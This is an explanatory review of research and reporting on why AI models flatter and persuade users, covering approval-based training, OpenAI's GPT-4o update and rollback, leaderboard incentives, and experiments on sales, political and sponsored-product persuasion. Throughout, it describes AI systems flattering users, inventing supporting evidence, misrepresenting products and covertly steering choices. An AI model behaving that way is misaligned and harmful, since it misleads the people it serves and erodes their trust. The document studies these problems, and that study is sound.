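They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with others. The difference seems to come from comparison, because the assistant made them feel almost as understood as their friends did, with much less effort. Users are unlikely to blame the chatbot for feeling slightly less satisfied with their friends, and the effect may even help the product by making the chatbot more attractive in comparison.

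The effects were small, and three weeks is a short time. About 84% of people with an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and those with the neutral or challenging version did not drop out significantly more often. But participants earned a bonus for finishing, so these figures are weak evidence of whether ordinary customers would have stayed.

### What users do when they notice

Some users recognize flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. People described testing ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas, asking the same question from opposite sides, and comparing its answers with Claude's or Gemini's.

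Users disagreed about whether flattery was bad. By a rough count based on word lists, 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behavior and 10% expressed positive ones. Some found the praise irritating or no longer knew which answers to trust. Others said the praise had helped them through depression or the aftermath of abuse, and a few compared it to the acceptance a therapist offers.

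Users who disliked the flattery often changed the product instead of leaving. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and some people learned to skip the compliments. A user who can switch off most of the flattery with a paragraph of instructions has little reason to choose an honest rival. However, some users complained that such instructions made the assistant less intelligent.

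A few people reported leaving ChatGPT. One had relied on it for a startup, found that it approved of every weak idea offered as a test, and wrote about switching to Grok. Such stories show that flattery can drive customers away, but not how many. The forum is a poor place to count them because people who leave ChatGPT have less reason to keep posting there, another case of survivorship bias. People who never noticed the flattery would not have complained about it either.

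### Whether knowing about flattery protects users

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a model in which users discount flattery. Suppose one buyer thinks a used car is worth $12,000 and another thinks it is worth $8,000. An assistant estimates $9,000, but it adds $500 for a user who leans high and subtracts $500 for one who leans low. If both buyers know this, they correct for it and recover the $9,000. If each then averages that figure with their own estimate, they end up at $10,500 and $8,500. The gap between them falls from $4,000 to $2,000, as it would with an honest assistant.

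Buyers who accepted the assistant's estimates at face value would end up $2,500 apart. If the assistant shifted its estimates by $2,500 when buyers expected only $500, they would stay $4,000 apart, much like the people who talked to the exaggerated version in the experiment. The model also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, perhaps because they had learned how much to discount its estimates.

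Discounting creates a problem for an honest new assistant. If it gives the optimistic buyer an honest estimate of $9,000, and she assumes the usual flattery, she will conclude that its real estimate is $8,500. Until it has a reputation for honesty, users will take its plain answers as harsher than they are.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, are much less confident that users can protect themselves. They simulate a user who wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that a vaccine is safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes an opinion, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports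 whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, even if it has to invent the evidence. She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability given new evidence.

If a user trusts the chatbot, each misleading item multiplies the odds she gives a false belief by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Starting from even odds, she will be more than 99% sure of the false belief once she has heard 12 more misleading items than truthful ones. With an impartial chatbot, users reach that level of false certainty in fewer than one conversation in 100. Chandra and colleagues found that with a chatbot that always flatters and invents evidence freely, they reach it in half of 100-round conversations.

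The chatbot can mislead her even if it reports only real evidence. When she states the false opinion, each of the two items has a 40% chance of supporting it, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.6²). A chatbot that always picks the agreeable item misleads her in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Each misleading item also makes her more likely to state the false opinion again.

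Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works, except for how often it flatters, which she must infer from its replies. She goes wrong far less often than a trusting user, but still more often than she would with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of the replies are sycophantic. At higher rates, she notices the sycophancy and stops believing the chatbot. If the chatbot reports only true evidence, its sycophancy is harder to detect, and it is riskier than an impartial one at every rate from 20% upward.

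The two models are compatible because they measure different things. Conlon and Schwardmann's users know roughly how much assistants flatter, so they correct for it on average. Chandra and colleagues count the unlucky minority for whom the errors accumulate over a long conversation. Neither an average over three-minute chats about savings and lotteries nor an ordinary user's good experience would reveal these people, even if each product with hundreds of millions of users had many thousands of them.

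Markets may control blatant flattery more easily than moderate flattery. Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly disliked blatant flattery, and the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' study recognize it when the chatbot invents its evidence. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to avoid it, but may settle on a moderate level that people like and that still badly misleads a few of them.

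A company might profit from these cases if they keep users talking longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that real conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. But users who were already deeply absorbed may have been more likely both to send or prompt such messages and to keep talking.

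### The missing evidence on switching

None of these studies observed real users switching products because one flattered them more. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions. Conlon and Schwardmann let people choose a chatbot for a later task, but only in an experiment where the choice had a small chance of counting. The 500 participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose an assistant after three turns with each, without paying for it or experiencing the consequences of their choice.

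A convincing test would follow people who have access to several assistants, before and after one of them becomes more or less flattering. Companies sometimes make such changes abruptly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The study would need to record which assistant people used for their next question, including questions about their personal lives, because the experiments suggest that people want different things from an assistant when they ask about those.

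The nearest field evidence concerns people returning to a single product. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) is about Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. In simulated conversations, selecting the replies that users seemed most likely to agree with increased predicted retention 95% as much as using a broad mix of signals about users' behavior. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which the researchers interpret as people revealing less rather than feeling better.

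In a live trial, a model trained on the broader mix brought more real users back, but the trial did not test flattery separately. Retention is also an ambiguous measure for a product like Ash. Someone who stops using it may have recovered, given up or found a chatbot that agrees with them more, and all three lower retention equally.

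## How user feedback and usage targets change an assistant

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people too much. The company then explained how it trains and tests ChatGPT, and journalists interviewed dozens of its employees. These accounts describe how ratings and return visits can make an assistant more flattering even if nobody at the company wants that.

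### From a rating to a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. The company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

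Staff then try the new model on prepared questions and safety tests, and experienced employees chat with it in what they call "vibe checks". If it seems promising, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a few users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product. If managers like the results, OpenAI releases the model to everyone, and its ratings can go into the next update.

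People who care about honesty can intervene at almost any stage, but they may not succeed. Engineers can include accuracy in the training reward, but user ratings may outweigh it. Testers can check for flattery, though OpenAI had no formal test for it before a launch in April 2025. Employees can object after trying the model informally, but a manager can overrule them. The manager can also refuse to release a model that scored well, which is much easier than withdrawing it after people have grown attached.

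### The arithmetic of training on approval

An idealized version of this training follows a simple formula. Suppose a company wants the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. The best it can do is to change the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

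Suppose 10% of an assistant's replies flatter the user, and flattery earns one extra unit of reward. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e (about 2.72). The odds rise from 1:9 to 2.72:9, so 23% of replies now flatter the user. At β = 3, training multiplies the odds by about 20, and 69% of replies flatter the user.

One unit of reward represents quite a large preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning people's choices into rewards, it means raters pick the flattering reply over the honest one 73% of the time. But hard enough training can make flattery common even when raters prefer it only slightly. If they pick the flattering reply 55% of the time, the extra reward is 0.2, and the share of flattering replies reaches 12% at β = 1, 17% at β = 3 and 45% at β = 10.

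As β increases, the average level of any trait rises at a rate equal to the covariance between that trait and the reward:

d(average trait) ÷ dβ = Cov(trait, reward)

In the example, the covariance starts at 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, so raising β from 0 to 0.1 increases the share of flattering replies by about 0.9 percentage points. The increase is fastest when half of all replies are flattering and slows as honest replies become rare.

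This is again the selection part of the Price equation, applied to replies instead of products. But it happens inside one company, so it counts as change within a product rather than market selection.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this mathematics to an assistant that agrees with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences. The paper shows that if the assistant almost never agrees with a particular mistake before training, there is little agreement for training to amplify. If one reply in 1,000 flatters at the start, instead of one in ten, the share of flattering replies at β = 3 is only 2%.

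They also show that the average reward for flattery can be misleading. In a hypothetical case, honest replies always earn a reward of 1, while nine in ten flattering replies earn nothing and the tenth, which is especially charming, earns 3. Flattery therefore earns only 0.3 on average, and light training (β = 0.5) reduces its share of replies from 10% to 8%. Heavy training (β = 3) raises that share to 82%, nearly all of it the charming kind. A company that checked only the lightly trained model would conclude that its reward discouraged flattery.

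Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

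The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of several replies. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores had favored agreement and less often on the others. The scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, as expected from the mathematics. However, the reward models were public, and companies may use better or worse ones. The questions also had correct answers, which excludes most of the personal conversations where flattery seems to appeal most.

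Part of the problem may be who rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that people rate agreement more highly when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share its mistaken assumptions. If this is right, replacing professional raters with users who click thumbs up or down would make an assistant more sycophantic, even if both groups liked compliments equally.

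### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including better memory and fresher data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flattering reply gains 1 unit from user ratings and loses 0.8 for inaccuracy. The net gain is 0.2, and at β = 3 the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 17%. If a new signal halves the weight on accuracy, the loss falls to 0.4, the net gain becomes 0.6, and the share rises to 40% instead, even though users like flattery no more than before.

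*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the ChatGPT update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

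The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought an update called HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". It launched the update anyway because users who tried it had liked it, and later called launching it "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained about absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The update also broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, which, as Fortune pointed out, forbid sycophancy. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

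*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. But the version OpenAI restored, from late March, also had this problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

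A company can easily miss gradual change if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose five updates in a row each multiply the odds of flattery by 1.22. The share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 12%, 14%, 17%, 20% and 23%. No single step looks alarming, and undoing the last update removes only about a quarter of the increase.

### What the A/B test could not show

The HH test comes close to the experiment that research on flattery has lacked, because it measured whether real users returned. But HH differed from the older version in several ways, so the memory or the fresher data, rather than flattery, may have brought people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figure for the increase.

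The protests are also hard to interpret. The people who complain online may not be typical users, and an absurd reply spreads quickly once posted. Or perhaps people enjoy each compliment until they notice the pattern. OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could find out whether it would have gained or lost users over several months.

An A/B test is even less able to detect rare harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT made ill, and some would have been ill anyway.

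Suppose an update raised that figure from 7 in 10,000 users to 8. In a test with 50,000 people on each version, the company would expect 35 cases with the old version and 40 with the new one, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about nine. Across 800 million users, the same update would affect 80,000 more people. The test would miss this increase even if the company were counting such cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

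### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model back. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Altman later said the company had botched the launch.

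This is direct evidence that a company can lose goodwill by making an assistant less flattering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of flattery. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Warmth is different from flattery, and in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer style made no significant difference to whether people would return. However, none of the participants in that experiment had spent a year talking to the same model.

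OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but let business and education customers use it inside their own customized assistants until April 3. By January, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate how many people wanted it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, who had to choose it over a newer default.

OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that GPT-5.3 Instant also reflected users' feedback, this time on tone and conversational flow. The warmth and enthusiasm settings may be a good compromise if people can add warmth without losing accuracy, but they could also let the people most drawn to flattery choose more of it.

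### Usage targets and the "code red"

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some of his colleagues objected, because until then they had cared mainly about whether their technology was impressive.

By October 2025, Turley was telling employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees. He declared a "Code Orange", and a memo attached to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

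In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents to improve ChatGPT. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote his memo, in which he asked for "better use of user signals", meaning training data that includes users' one-click feedback. They say that relying on such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects.

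Executives also discussed the push openly. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* quotes Turley as wanting ChatGPT to feel "more intuitive and personal", and Fortune (2025) reported remarks by the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, about speeding up improvements to the models. Some of the other evidence is much less solid:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
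| The April 2025 update trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI launched it despite expert testers' doubts | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT since 2023 | Turley, in an interview |
| Altman asked for "better use of user signals" | A memo that the Journal quotes |
| OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily users | A memo that the Times describes but does not quote |
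| Users returned more often to HH | Four unnamed employees |
| Training on user signals produced a "wow" increase in daily users | One unnamed person who worked on the model |

The documents show that OpenAI wanted more daily users and trained on what users liked. The claim that this training brought in more users rests on anonymous accounts. Eight US states alleged in October 2026 that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). But training on user approval can produce flattery without any such plan.

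A target for daily users is less harmful than a target for minutes of use. Someone who asks one question and leaves counts as much as someone who chats for six hours, so the company gains nothing on this measure by prolonging a conversation, though it still gains if people form a habit of returning.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is a reasonable measure for a tool, but in a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may cause harm, or lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but in either case a company can't assume that it helps its heaviest users most.

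### Leaderboards based on votes

A company whose own customers value honesty may still have a reason to train its assistant for approval, because journalists, investors and rivals watch public rankings. The best-known ranking is Chatbot Arena, also called LM Arena, which began in 2023. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The voter usually judges a single exchange and does not have to face the consequences of the advice. Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias toward agreement when, as here, the person judging the answers also wrote the prompt.

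*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the highest-scoring of 27 versions inflates the score through survivorship bias, even if all 27 are equally good. If luck typically moves a model's score by 10 points, the best of 27 will look about 20 points better than it is. When the versions do differ, the company also learns which style voters like.

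Companies can also learn from the voters more directly, by training on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received about 20% and 19% of all the site's data, while 83 models that anyone could download shared about 30%. When they raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in an experiment, the model's win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

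Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely its model appeared. They disclose this, and it does not undermine the counts of private tests. But they did not measure flattery, and some of what the models learned from the data may have been useful.

The Journal's reporting on GPT-4o links training on user feedback to flattery, and *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces that reporting more fully. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained on their choices, a method that people involved called "local user preference optimization". According to people who worked on the model, early versions with a lot of this training hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on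 LM Arena. Engineers kept using the method for later updates despite warnings from some colleagues.

Voters may have noticed clearer explanations that the internal tests missed, or liked being agreed with. Either way, the leaderboard gave OpenAI another reason to continue. In his "code red" memo, Altman gave the top of LM Arena as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve.

### What companies can do about it

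Shapira and colleagues use the same mathematics to propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They work out the smallest change to the training that keeps this agreement from rising above its original level. In the example where flattery earned one extra unit of reward, the penalty would be one unit, and the share of flattering replies would stay at 10% however hard the company trained.

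Agreement is hard to recognize. A model can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections, and users often take a neutral answer as approval. If the program that detects agreement makes mistakes, training will favor replies whose agreement it misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, but in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a flattering assistant felt increasingly understood. That assistant might therefore have scored well in a survey of long-term satisfaction too. To measure whether an assistant benefits its users, a company would have to ask about something other than the product, such as whether users made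 up with their friends or whether their decisions turned out well. Measuring this takes months, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

OpenAI also said that it would test for sycophancy before each launch and would block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when the A/B test looked good. Withholding a model that users like is the most direct way to break the loop. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company does this, because it has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release.

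There is some evidence of improvement in the most serious cases. OpenAI said in October 2025 that changes to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%. The company measured this itself, against its own rules, but outsiders also found progress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

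The results for everyday flattery are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend across companies' models since 2024. In 2026 Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that its assistant Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Users can rarely check an answer about either one, so their ratings are unlikely to correct the problem.

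## AI trained or paid to persuade

Flattery gives users something they enjoy, even when it harms them. Persuasion can work against them more directly, because the organization behind the AI system may be a shop that wants to sell them the wrong product or a campaign that wants their votes. It can train or instruct a model to win sales or votes, even if users don't like the system or come back to it.

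### Models that compete for customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small AI models to win customers, votes and likes, then checked whether the models had become less honest. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

In the sales task, the model turned an electronic product's Amazon description into a one-paragraph pitch. In the elections task, it turned a real candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, a news article into a post. The instructions always required it to stay faithful to the source.

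GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, who read two competing texts, commented on them and chose one. The characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two texts for the same product, candidate or article, and the researchers trained it to write more like the one most characters preferred. This resembles the training on user approval that makes assistants flatter people, but is simpler. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments, so that it could learn why they preferred a text.

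They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to search the texts for harmful content. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won | Type of harm | Texts with harm before | Texts with harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% |
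| Sales, Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% |
| | | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% / 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.45% / 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% |
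| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% / 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% / 1.37% |

El and Zou measured an increase in harm in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more likes while spreading less disinformation. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half, while sales hardly changed. The increase was about five pitches per 1,000, and GPT-4o's count of such pitches from the untrained model varied by about two per 1,000 between runs.

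The labels also cover some fairly mild conduct. "Disinformation" means any number not in the source, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. "Populism" means phrases like "fight for the people", which many human candidates use. Misrepresentation is closer to ordinary fraud. For example, one pitch promised a silicone watch case when the product description didn't mention the material.

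Two of the three comparisons in the paper's abstract combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9-point gain by a version of Llama with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, which come from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. The Llama version's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%. The social media figures all come from a single model. When the figures are paired correctly, harm still rises alongside success, so the main finding holds.

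The finding was weaker with a different audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as many contests on average as the untrained ones in every task, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, compared with 18 of 20 in the original experiment. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every combination, while the other harms often fell.

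### Did deception win the sales?

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

This suggests that the simulated shoppers' preferences were fairly close to those of real people, but it is weak evidence that people reward deception. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, only one or two of the 49 would have been deceptive. Participants must mostly have liked something else about the pitches, perhaps their style.

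Misleading pitches also explain little of the gain in simulated sales. In 1,000 contests, the trained Llama won 59 more than it would have in an even match and wrote about three more misleading pitches than before training. Even if each of those three turned a loss into a win, they would explain only a twentieth of the gain. Invented numbers could have mattered more on social media, where Qwen won 75 more contests and wrote 31 more posts containing them.

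The simulated customers also never receive the watch case, find out what it is made of, send it back or write a review. El and Zou accept that real users might penalize fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

Misleading pitches might remain profitable even if individual customers learn from being misled. Suppose the trained Llama wins 559 customers out of 1,000 and misleads about 15 of them. If all 15 leave for good, its seller still has about 544 customers, while the rival with the untrained model has 441. To make the misleading pitches unprofitable, the victims would have to warn many other people, or a regulator would have to step in. But if checking pitches were cheap, the seller could delete the few false ones and keep nearly all of the gain.

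The advantage shrinks if the rival trains its model too. When El and Zou set the two trained versions of Llama against each other, they nearly tied, yet both misled customers more often than the untrained model. The experiment shows that competition can make a model deceptive even when it is instructed to be truthful, but it doesn't show that deceptive sellers would beat honest ones among buyers who learn from experience.

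A seller could copy the method with little computing power, since each training run took an hour or two on a single graphics chip. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion with real people on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

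The versions of the AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word text, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Tailoring arguments to the individual added just 0.4 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

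Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for models anyone can download, and made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For leading commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

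Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setup, which the researchers estimated would move opinion by 15.9 points, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate. In the average setup, it made between five and six, and 16% of them (about one) were inaccurate.

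The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that checking facts might make a campaign only slightly less persuasive. The main disadvantage would be the cost of checking, which a careless rival would avoid.

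Companies can also make a model more persuasive without intending to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and 12.5 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. The March version dates from about the same time as the flattering version that OpenAI restored after its failed April update. OpenAI's training methods are private, so outsiders can't tell what caused the change.

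Participants in these experiments were paid, and few people would otherwise spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that only about 0.01% of American chats with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. But campaigns can start the conversation themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that some campaigns already use AI to exchange messages with voters. Its own experiments found that AI persuaded people better than expert humans did, in a comparison that included elite debaters.

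Anthropic has since relaxed one of its limits on such uses. In November 2026, it ended its blanket ban on personalized vote targeting by campaigns that use Claude, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). If personalization adds as little to persuasion as Hackenburg and colleagues found, the change may matter less than it sounds.

### Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

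Sellers can also pay to influence someone else's chatbot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. Some used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time.

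| How the researchers promoted books | People who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

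People chose sponsored books significantly more often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, but not when they simply used a chatbot instead of a search page. The warning and labels hardly weakened the effect of the instruction. The models praised sponsored books and personalized the pitch, but people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot also raised doubts about the others or described them flatly. The models rarely invented facts, so a fact-checker would find little to object to in most of these conversations.

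Participants could then swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. Another explanation is that many participants probably didn't care much which book they got, since most preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The chatbot's effect could be smaller for purchases that matter more to people, such as a laptop or a pension.

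The sponsored books were also, on average, as good as the others, so the steering did readers little harm. But a real advertiser may pay most to promote the product with the highest profit margin. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which reviews this and similar experiments, points out that product choices don't measure how much the buyer benefits.

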